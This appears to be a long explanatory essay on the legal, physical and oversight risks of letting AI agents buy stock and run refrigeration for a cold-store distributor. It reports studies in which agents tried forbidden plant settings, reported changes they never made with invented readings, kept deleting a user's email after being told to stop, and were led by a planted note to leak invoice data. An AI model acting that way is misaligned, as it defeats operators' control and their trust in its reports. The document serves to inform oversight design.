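An agent can create a debt without making a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused him a refund.

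Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The British Columbia tribunal that heard his small claim said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada had carelessly misled him and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The chatbot only produced text. Its answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline argued its case poorly. Still, the same reasoning could apply to an agent that promises a supplier a long-term order during a negotiation.

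### A $40,000 order of fish

On a Tuesday night, the cold store's agent goes to a supplier's website to order the usual 40 cases of cod for $4,000. It enters 400 cases, for $40,000. The supplier ships them on Wednesday with an invoice due in 30 days. The purchasing clerk learns of the mistake on Thursday, when the delivery arrives.

The distributor had told the agent to order at most twice the usual quantity, or 80 cases, so the order exceeded the agent's instructions. A human clerk would have lacked actual authority to place it, and the supplier would have had to argue that a tenfold order still looked authorized. Because the agent is software, the supplier can instead argue that it was the distributor's tool and that its output was the distributor's own act. The limit probably won't defeat that argument if the supplier never saw it.

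**Mistake.** If the purchasing clerk had typed the extra zero into an automated website that offered no chance to correct it, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* could have helped. It lets an individual cancel the effect of such an error by promptly telling the other side, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. This right doesn't cover errors that an electronic agent makes. For those, the Act's comments refer to any error-checking procedure the parties agreed on, and otherwise to the general law of mistake.

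Under that general law, an American buyer can usually escape a contract because of its own serious mistake if the seller had reason to know of the mistake and the buyer doesn't bear the risk of it. The supplier will reply that the distributor accepted the risk when it let an agent order unsupervised. It could also argue, as in Quoine, that the distributor was wrong only about how its software would behave.

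**What the supplier could have known.** The case probably turns on this.

| What happened at the supplier | Can the distributor escape the contract? |
|---|---|
| An employee noticed the tenfold jump, suspected an error and shipped anyway | Probably |
| An employee asked, and the purchasing clerk confirmed 400 cases | Almost certainly not |
| An employee asked, and the agent confirmed 400 cases | Probably not, since the supplier had checked |
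| Software accepted the order and nobody looked at it | Not under the Quoine majority's test; possibly under Mance's or UNCITRAL's |

Even Mance's test might not let the distributor in the last row out of its contract. Only a fundamental error could explain a price 250 times the market rate, but a customer might order ten times the usual amount at the usual price because it has won a contract or expects a shortage. The distributor's best evidence would be a long run of 40-case orders, ideally with a supplier who knows how much the distributor's freezer holds.

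If the distributor can get out of the contract, it returns the fish and doesn't owe the price, though it may have to cover the supplier's freight. If it can't, it can either keep the fish or refuse them and pay damages. If the supplier resells the 400 cases for $30,000, which is $10,000 below the contract price, and spends an extra $2,000 on transport and storage, it loses $12,000. Keeping the fish may cost the distributor less. At 40 cases a week, they would last ten weeks, so the distributor would mainly lose freezer space and have cash tied up.

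Whatever the clerk decides, the first step is to tell the supplier at once. Until the two sides agree, the clerk should keep the fish frozen and sell none of it, because selling part of it could count as accepting the order.

### Do weaker models get worse deals?

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested language models against each other in simulated bargaining, with one agent trying to lower a price and the other defending it. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, won larger discounts as buyers and kept higher prices as sellers. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. The choice of seller model affected the price significantly more than the choice of buyer model.

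*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how buyers and sellers split the surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would take. Each side knew only its own limit. As a buyer, o3 got 44–50% of the surplus whether the goods were cheap or expensive, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42–48%. Weaker models were less consistent; DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller, for example, fell from 55% for the cheapest goods to 45% for the most expensive.

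Other results don't fit a simple ranking. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o was far better at selling than the older GPT-3.5, by nearly 20 points in English, but GPT-3.5 consistently gained the largest advantages as a buyer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents bargained over a house, and some buyers were in a weak position because their instructions gave them a growing family and no other leads. Two small models performed very differently. GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when it had the stronger position.

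The principal with the weaker model often did worse, but not always. Most of these models are now old, and the distributor couldn't tell from a general ranking which current model buys fish best. It should test models as buyers, using its own products and prices.

The format of a negotiation can also affect how the buyer and seller split the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents that could exchange free-form messages with agents limited to a structured format. With Gemini 3 Flash, the buyer's share was 51.4% with messages and 45.9% without them. With some other models, messages helped the seller instead. If the distributor would pay up to $4,400 for 40 cases and the supplier would accept $3,600, the surplus is $800, and a difference of 5.5 percentage points is worth $44. More than 270 such losses would be needed to equal the $12,000 from one mistaken order.

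Two-party bargaining also leaves out the choice of whom to bargain with. Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), includes this choice. Some agents represented invented customers, and others represented invented businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents had to search for suitable businesses, ask about products and prices, compare proposals and pay. They didn't know the prices at first, and the businesses' agents didn't know the customers' budgets.

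The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Buying a stronger model would not have removed this bias. The distributor could counter it by having a program collect quotes until a fixed time and give them to the agent together, in random order.

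### Terms to agree on beforehand

The distributor can avoid most of the argument over the $40,000 order by settling three points with each supplier in advance. A clause might read:

> Our purchasing agent may order up to $8,000 of goods at a time. A larger order binds us only after our purchasing clerk confirms it by telephone. Either side may cancel an order that its software placed or accepted, at no cost, until noon on the next working day or until loading begins, whichever comes first.

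**A published limit.** The first sentence means that the supplier can't reasonably believe the distributor authorized 400 cases. It should be in a contract the supplier has signed, because a notice on a website may not count. Quoine had posted a statement that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that none of its contract terms gave it that right. The limit should cap the size of an order without revealing the highest price per case the distributor would pay, because a supplier's agent could use that price in bargaining.

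**Confirmation above a stated value.** The supplier should confirm any order above a stated value by calling a number that only the clerk answers, so that the agent cannot give the confirmation itself. In most US states, this step can also have a legal effect, because the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* recognizes callbacks as a procedure for detecting errors. If both sides have agreed to use callbacks, and the supplier ships without making a call that would have revealed a mistake, the distributor can cancel the effect of the order, provided that it followed the procedure itself.

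**A cooling-off period** gives the distributor time to cancel mistakes below the limit, such as an order for $8,000 of haddock instead of cod. It has to end before loading because the supplier's costs rise quickly after that. The distributor also has to have somebody read the agent's orders each morning. Suppliers may resist the term, since a buyer's agent could order from three of them and cancel two. Restricting cancellation to genuine errors would prevent this but bring back disputes about what counts as an error.

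The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for business contracts. The institute has not yet approved the working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). In one version of the terms, an action outside the contract's limits counts as an "unexpected outcome" and doesn't bind the party whose system took it, as long as that party gives prompt notice. The distributor would then not have to prove what the supplier knew. But each side also promises to configure its system to match the contract, so a distributor that never entered the $8,000 limit in its software could owe the supplier compensation.

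The signed agreement should also override any terms that the agent accepts on a supplier's website. According to the comments to the American act, a person who clicks "I agree" has normally signed. Without such a provision, an agent that clicks the same button at checkout could accept terms that make every order final.

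## Letting an agent operate physical equipment

A contract can let the distributor cancel a mistaken order for cod. But if a wrong refrigeration setting thaws the cod, correcting the setting takes seconds and doesn't undo the damage. Physical equipment also responds slowly, its sensor readings can be misleading, and people may be standing next to it.

It is easy to underestimate how slowly equipment can respond. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents adjust a real air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. The temperature in its test chamber has a time constant of about three hours, meaning that it moves about 63% of the way to its final value in the three hours after a change of setting. In the first ten minutes it moves only about 5% of the way. An agent that checks after ten minutes could conclude that its command did nothing and send a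 bigger one, and the chamber would overshoot hours later.

Some of the same plant's sensors can mislead. One humidity sensor in the chamber reads too high, others are unreliable in the very dry air where the plant mostly operates, and one status flag can indicate normal operation during an abnormal cycle. The operators know this, but an agent doesn't unless someone includes it in the prompt. In tests on recorded data, agents avoided the most tempting misinterpretation in 61% of trials when they had only the names and units of the readings, and in 80% when they also had a written description of the plant and its known faults. Leaving such lessons in a searchable journal hardly helped, because the agents used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. If the thermometer by the cold store's door reads high after every delivery, that fact belongs in the agent's prompt.

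People near the equipment need protection that doesn't depend on the agent. An agent that restarts a fan can injure the technician repairing it. Technicians normally padlock the power switch in the off position before reaching into a machine, and this still works when an agent runs the machine, because the fan has no power. Telling the agent in its prompt that the fan is under repair is much weaker protection, because it depends on the agent acting on that information.

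### Three ways to connect an agent

The distributor can connect its agent to the refrigeration in three ways:

1. **The agent advises.** It recommends −19 °C, and an employee enters the setting.
2. **The agent sets a target.** It enters −19 °C as the set point, and an ordinary controller keeps the room at that temperature by switching the compressor on and off.
3. **The agent drives the equipment.** It switches the compressor and opens the valves itself.

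A language model is best suited to setting a target for the ordinary controller. The controller reacts within seconds and keeps working if the agent loses its internet connection, whereas an agent that drives the compressor directly could lose its connection and leave the compressor off. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, considers letting the model operate nearer the machinery, but only if a fast, certified element outside the model guarantees safety.

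An agent could also remove the controller's limits by rewriting its program. The programming assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) can write code for industrial controllers, but an engineer must explicitly confirm before the code goes to the machine. The cold store's agent needs only the right to enter a set point.

### Data centre cooling before language models

AI systems began controlling cooling equipment well before language-model agents existed. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked and carried out the recommendations themselves, and told the developers that this took too much effort. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

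Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the system rejected any action in which it had low confidence. It checked the best remaining actions against limits that the operators had set. The local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI system broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to ordinary rules at any time.

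Gamble and Gao reported that savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the system with the plant's past performance, so other changes could have contributed to the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that the earlier system's 40% figure has drawn criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

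Later results are mostly smaller. DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane tested reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, at two commercial sites. It saved about 9% at one and 13% at the other, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The 2026 paper on data centre cooling cites savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load in a tropical facility, and says the use of such methods in large data centres is still at an early stage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the published figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

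*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the two commercial tests that a system can guarantee limits on its own actions but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within a limit. At the cold store, an agent could guarantee that it will never enter a set point above −18 °C, but the room could still warm to 0 °C if the compressor failed.

### Language models at a grid operator and a plant

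California's grid operator, CAISO, uses language-model agents to review requests to take generators or power lines out of service. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the agents analyse more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes. Staff see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and doesn't report how often it misses a dangerous outage. NLR, a US energy laboratory, is also developing a language-model tool that advises control room operators (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). Both tools advise people and don't switch anything on the grid.

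Joo and Kim's agents did change a working plant. The researchers gave them a goal, such as warming the chamber by 0.6 °C, without saying which setting they were allowed to change. A separate safety program checked each command for four things:

1. whether the agent was allowed to change that setting
2. whether the new value was within the permitted range
3. whether a person had recently changed anything at the plant
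4. whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one

The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. In one of the two failures, the agent sent no commands for three hours. In the other, it kept asking for changes after reaching its limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

The safety program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands tried to change a forbidden setting, usually the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's own instructions recommend adjusting together with the supply air. The agents could learn their limits only from refusals, so these attempts weren't disobedience. They do show that an agent that knows a plant well will try to use every control connected to its goal. This is consistent with the high rates of overreach on shared controls in Ji and colleagues' software tests.

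In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had never made. One sent no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it found that the setting hadn't moved, it said the plant was the reason for the difference. Fourteen short runs at one plant can't show how common this is, but the distributor should take its temperatures and settings from the controller's log and never from the agent's reports.

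### What the official guidance recommends

The refrigeration controller is an example of operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The main official guidance on using AI there is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. Several of its recommendations apply directly to the cold store:

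- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and fabricate data.
- Operators should limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.
- Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and thresholds that trigger the return.
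- Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI system against other evidence, including their own senses.

The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't rule out an agent that adjusts a set point, because CISA and its partners accept safety thresholds as a way to bring in a person when needed. They recommend first asking whether an established technology would do the job. For the cold store, a timer that cools the room when electricity is cheap might achieve much of the saving.

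In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre, CISA and four other agencies published guidance on AI agents in general. The agencies are stricter here, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want limits that agents can't override, and people to decide in advance which actions need approval. On a strict reading, running refrigeration that protects $500,000 of stock is not a low-risk task unless something other than the agent keeps the stock safe. In October, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST added ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

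A white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, examines AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The paper doesn't bind grid operators. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that agents should never control systems that operate the bulk grid, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. That argument is stronger for a grid than for a cold store, where a single upper limit on temperature guards against most of the danger to the stock. Whether it is safe to switch off one power line depends on the state of many others, so a command can stay within simple limits and still cause a blackout.

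### A safety system the agent can't reach

A separate thermostat can enforce that upper limit. It has to work even if the agent, its instructions and the ordinary controller are all wrong, so it needs its own sensor and its own wiring to the compressor, and it must not be connected to a network. If it shared a thermometer with the agent and that thermometer stuck at −20 °C, neither would detect the warming.

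Safety checks in software are easier to add but less independent. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language-model agent operates a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers of material. The machine's control software applies the same interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions, to the agent as to people at the control panel. The software approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a test, but the researchers haven't tested it against deliberate attempts to break it. A fault in the control software could also disable the interlocks. The checks protect only the machine. They have no model of the coating process, so they can't detect a recipe that would produce a bad mirror.

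The fallback state depends on the equipment. Many machines are safest when off, but a freezer has to stay on. The agencies' advice that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the problem to a person is sound, provided that this doesn't also shut down equipment that needs to keep running. If the freezer's controller receives no valid command for an hour, it should return the freezer to −20 °C and hold it there.

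Staff also need to be able to run the refrigeration by hand. In a SANS Institute survey cited by an industry coalition, only 15% of respondents thought their organization could keep everything running by hand for more than two days (The IT Nerd, 2026: *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The cold store might need manual control for only one night, but the staff on duty have to know how to start the compressor.

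### How long the cold store's staff have

Suppose the agent may move the set point up to two degrees either side of −20 °C to save electricity. When it is 20 °C outside, raising the set point to −18 °C cuts the heat leaking in by about 5%, because the temperature difference falls from 40 degrees to 38. If the refrigeration uses $100 of electricity a day, that saves about $5 a day.

The earlier estimate of a 0.01% chance that a setting ruins the stock gave an expected loss of $50, ten times the saving. If a separate thermostat catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes, the expected loss falls to 50 cents and the saving becomes worthwhile. The distributor can't assume the thermostat is that reliable, so staff should regularly warm its sensor and check that the compressor starts.

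Suppose the stock warms by 1 °C an hour without refrigeration, and the distributor must discard it if it reaches −10 °C. At −15 °C, the thermostat overrides both the agent and the controller, runs the compressor at full power and phones the engineer.

| Set point when cooling stops | Time until the thermostat acts | Time from then until the stock spoils | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22 °C | 7 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours |
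| −20 °C | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| −18 °C | 3 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |

If the agent caused the problem, for instance by entering 20 instead of −20 on a controller that should have rejected it, the thermostat restarts the compressor and the stock is safe. If the compressor has failed, the thermostat can only alert the staff, who then have five hours to act, whatever set point the agent had chosen.

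An engineer who needs two hours to arrive and an hour and a half to make the repair would finish in time. But if a door has also stuck open and the stock warms by 2 °C an hour, the staff have only two and a half hours. The distributor can work backwards to find a safer limit:

**thermostat limit = spoilage temperature − (warming rate × response time)**

With a fast warming rate of 2 °C an hour and a response time of 3.5 hours, the limit is −10 − 7 = −17 °C. That is only one degree above the agent's warmest permitted setting, so the agent's range can't grow much without causing false alarms. Placing the thermostat's sensor among the cartons would help, because the temperature there changes less than the air temperature when a door opens for a delivery.

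The distributor should measure the response time in a drill, preferably at night. If the drill takes five hours, the formula gives a limit of −20 °C, which is the normal set point. The distributor would then need a faster response, such as a standby compressor that the night staff can start themselves.

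## Where human approval works and where it fails

A drill can measure how fast the cold store's staff respond to an alarm, but in an approval step they have to notice a wrong request without one. In the expected-loss formula, approval raises c, the chance that somebody catches a wrong action in time. It doesn't improve the agent's choices or reduce the loss when one goes wrong. If the approver agrees to everything, c is zero, and the step adds only a delay and a record of who agreed, which may later be used to blame that person.

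The software around the model also has to block actions until a person approves them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

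Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests for single actions, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of proposed plans.

The 97% approval rate could reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. To test how well people review, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Automated checks caught far more of the same commands.

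The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. People protecting their own data would probably do better, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The drop to 5% is also uncertain, because the testers who got through fifty requests may have included more of the people who clicked quickly. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making automated checks the default. I would not assume that the 13.6% rate applies everywhere, but even if it were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still go through.

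Users may reject plans more often because a plan comes before the work starts and they can compare it with what they wanted. A request to run one command arrives in the middle of the work and may mean little by itself. But users also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans more often.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and the planted command suggests that many people who believe they read requests would still miss a bad one.

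### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

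Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts it less favourably: experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but about 91% of turns still run without an interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

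Interrupting also requires time to react. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even an attentive user would probably have been too late.

The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. A person's involvement also doesn't mean that they approved the action. The 0.8% comes from a sample in which nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the researchers couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

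If the 0.8% figure applied to the cold store, one or two of its 200 weekly actions would be irreversible. The true number is probably higher, because its agent pays suppliers and handles perishable goods. Still, asking for approval only for irreversible actions would produce far fewer requests than asking for every action.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists knew about this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who supervise automatic control systems in factories and aircraft. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the same way, people can click "approve" without noticing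 what they are approving.

She also saw a contradiction in installing an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. Meanwhile, the operator loses the skill and detailed knowledge of the plant that checking requires.

Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work and reports a similar pattern with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code passed all the visible tests but contained a hidden defect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

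Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. A test with a refund would have revealed the mistake. Most had made some effort to check the result, but often by rerunning the example they already had, which couldn't reveal it.

Knowing the programming language seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

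### When reviewers do better

People performed much better in Yan's experiment, which simulated a day with a personal assistant. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, each with a plain description of the action. More than a third of those requests were bad, which would keep people alert. In real work, people may see hundreds of harmless requests between two bad ones.

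The description the reviewer sees matters because a permitted action can complete something the user has forbidden. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

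Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers such requests in one of four formats:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
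| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information roughly halved the unsafe approvals and doubled the time. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each format. Half the requests were malicious, so these rates are probably too optimistic for everyday use. But a long log is clearly not enough by itself. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a detailed list of an agent's steps.

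### One serious mistake a week

Suppose the cold store's agent takes 200 actions a week, one of them seriously wrong, and each needs the purchasing clerk's approval. Over 50 working weeks, the clerk answers 10,000 requests, of which 50 are seriously wrong. A clerk who catches 13.6% of those stops about seven and lets 43 through. If the clerk's catch rate falls to 5%, as the testers' did late in their sessions, 47 or 48 get through.

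Now suppose the agent asks about only ten steps a week, and the clerk has time to study each one and catches 60%.

| What the clerk reviews | Serious mistakes stopped in a year | Serious mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions, catching 13.6% | 7 | 43 |
| Ten steps that include every serious mistake, catching 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Ten steps that include half the serious mistakes, catching 60% | 15 | 35 |

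The choice of which steps to review matters as much as the reviewer's attention. If the clerk catches 60% of the mistakes on the short list, reviewing only that list stops more mistakes than reviewing everything, as long as the list includes more than about 23% of all mistakes (13.6 ÷ 60). If the clerk catches only 30%, the list has to include more than about 45%.

Twenty serious mistakes a year would still be far too many. Approval works better when a system enforces limits first. If the ordering system and the bank reject nine out of ten of the wrong moves, only five a year reach the clerk, and a clerk who catches 13.6% of those lets through about four.

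### Placing the approval steps

A weekly plan is a good place for the first approval. On Monday morning, the agent could submit its intended orders, with the quantity, cost and expected days of stock for each product. The clerk can compare the whole list with last week's sales and upcoming holidays, which is impossible when the orders arrive one at a time. The ordering system then accepts orders that match the approved plan and sends any others back to the clerk, so the agent can't depart from the plan without the clerk's review.

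The second place is just before an irreversible step. For a large order of cod, that means before the supplier loads the van.

Long tasks may need a check along the way even when every step is reversible. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30 and the user notices only at the end, 25 later steps may be wasted. If the user catches it in a check at step 10, only five would be. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time to find and repair errors. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model minimizes time rather than harm, so it can't replace a check before an irreversible step.

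A request should state the effect in terms the approver uses. "Submit order: cod, quantity 40" would hide the mistake with the crates. A useful request might read:

> Buy 480 cases of frozen cod for $48,000. The usual order is 40 cases for $4,000. At normal sales, this will last twelve weeks. The supplier accepts cancellations until it loads the van at 7 a.m. on Thursday.

The ordering system has to calculate these figures from the supplier's form and past orders. If the agent wrote the request, it would describe a normal order of 40 cases, because that is how the agent has interpreted the purchase. Hossain and colleagues likewise take their facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from its own account. Bainbridge had recommended checking the effects of actions in most cases, since this works however someone produced the effect.

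The approver needs enough knowledge to judge the request and enough time to use it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state, and current interfaces don't support this well. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A night guard who gets a request about cod at 3 a.m. has neither the background nor the time to acquire it. The request should wait for the clerk unless waiting is dangerous, as it may be with refrigeration.

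An attacker may also exploit tired approvers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. The distributor can limit daily requests and pause the agent when it exceeds the limit, since a sudden increase in requests is itself a warning sign.

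The distributor can measure its own value of c by occasionally planting a wrong request that has no effect if approved. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. The distributor should therefore tell the clerk that tests will occur and reveal each one afterwards. If the clerk approves most of the planted requests, the distributor should shorten the list of approvals or improve the requests before relying on the clerk's approval.

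### The case for approving every step

Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and there is a serious case for such rules.

Even poor reviewing can be worth its cost. If each serious mistake at the cold store costs $10,000, stopping seven a year saves about $70,000. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, so reviewing 10,000 requests would take only 22 hours. This estimate leaves out the cost of interruptions and waiting. The agent acts around the clock, so a clerk who works 40 hours a week is absent for about three quarters of its actions, and roughly 150 of the 200 would have to wait. The saving also disappears if managers trust the approvals enough to remove the spending caps.

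When a person approves only a short list of important steps, the list can leave out a dangerous one. Nobody would have listed "migrate diff", a harmless-sounding command that led to the loss of 22 database tables. A person who reviews every command will at least see it, but may not recognize the danger.

Yan's results also support individual approval over a popular alternative, standing rules. Some participants wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. That rate may be high partly because participants who chose "never" for a category didn't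 see those requests. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, whereas the cold store's spending caps and temperature range block an action without asking anyone.

Step-by-step approval makes the most sense when there are few steps, any of them could do grave damage, and the reviewer has no other work to do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. Suppose the distributor's agent is helping to restore the stock database after a failure, using twenty commands. A programmer who knows the database can compare each command with a written recovery plan and check which database it will change. Even at five minutes per command, the review would take less than two hours, and the agent could wait.

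## Changing duties and records inside the institution

A clerk who approves an agent's payments is one part of an older system of checks that accountants call separation of duties, in which different people request, approve, carry out and record a transaction. One person's mistake then has to get past the others, and anyone who wants to steal needs an accomplice.

Before the distributor had an agent, it might have bought cod like this. The warehouse supervisor asked for 40 cases, and the purchasing clerk approved the order. When the van arrived, a warehouse worker counted the cases. Someone in accounts compared the order, the delivery note and the invoice, then paid the supplier. A bookkeeper entered the payment in the ledger and later checked the ledger against the bank statement. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a large company,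 with an agent doing part of the accounts work.

### How one agent joins four duties

The cold store's agent can do all of this alone. It notices that cod is low, which serves as the request. The order is within its mandate, so no one else has to approve it. It then pays the invoice and updates the stock records and the ledger. Staff at the distributor connected the agent to one system at a time, and each connection saved somebody some work, but nobody decided to abolish the separation of duties.

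Suppose the supplier sends 30 cases instead of 40 but invoices $4,000 for all 40. A warehouse worker who counted them would write 30 on the delivery note, and accounts would hold the payment. The agent cannot count the cases, so it fills in the delivery note from the supplier's shipping email, which gives 40. The order, the delivery note and the invoice now agree, and the distributor pays $1,000 for cod it never got. The three-way match fails because it depends on the delivery note coming from somebody who saw the delivery.

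A routine review of access rights may miss this, because the agent appears as a buyer in the ordering system and as a bookkeeper in the ledger, and neither account has unusual rights. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* therefore asks whether companies check separation of duties across the whole transaction or only for each identity within each system.

The distributor can restore the separation in three ways.

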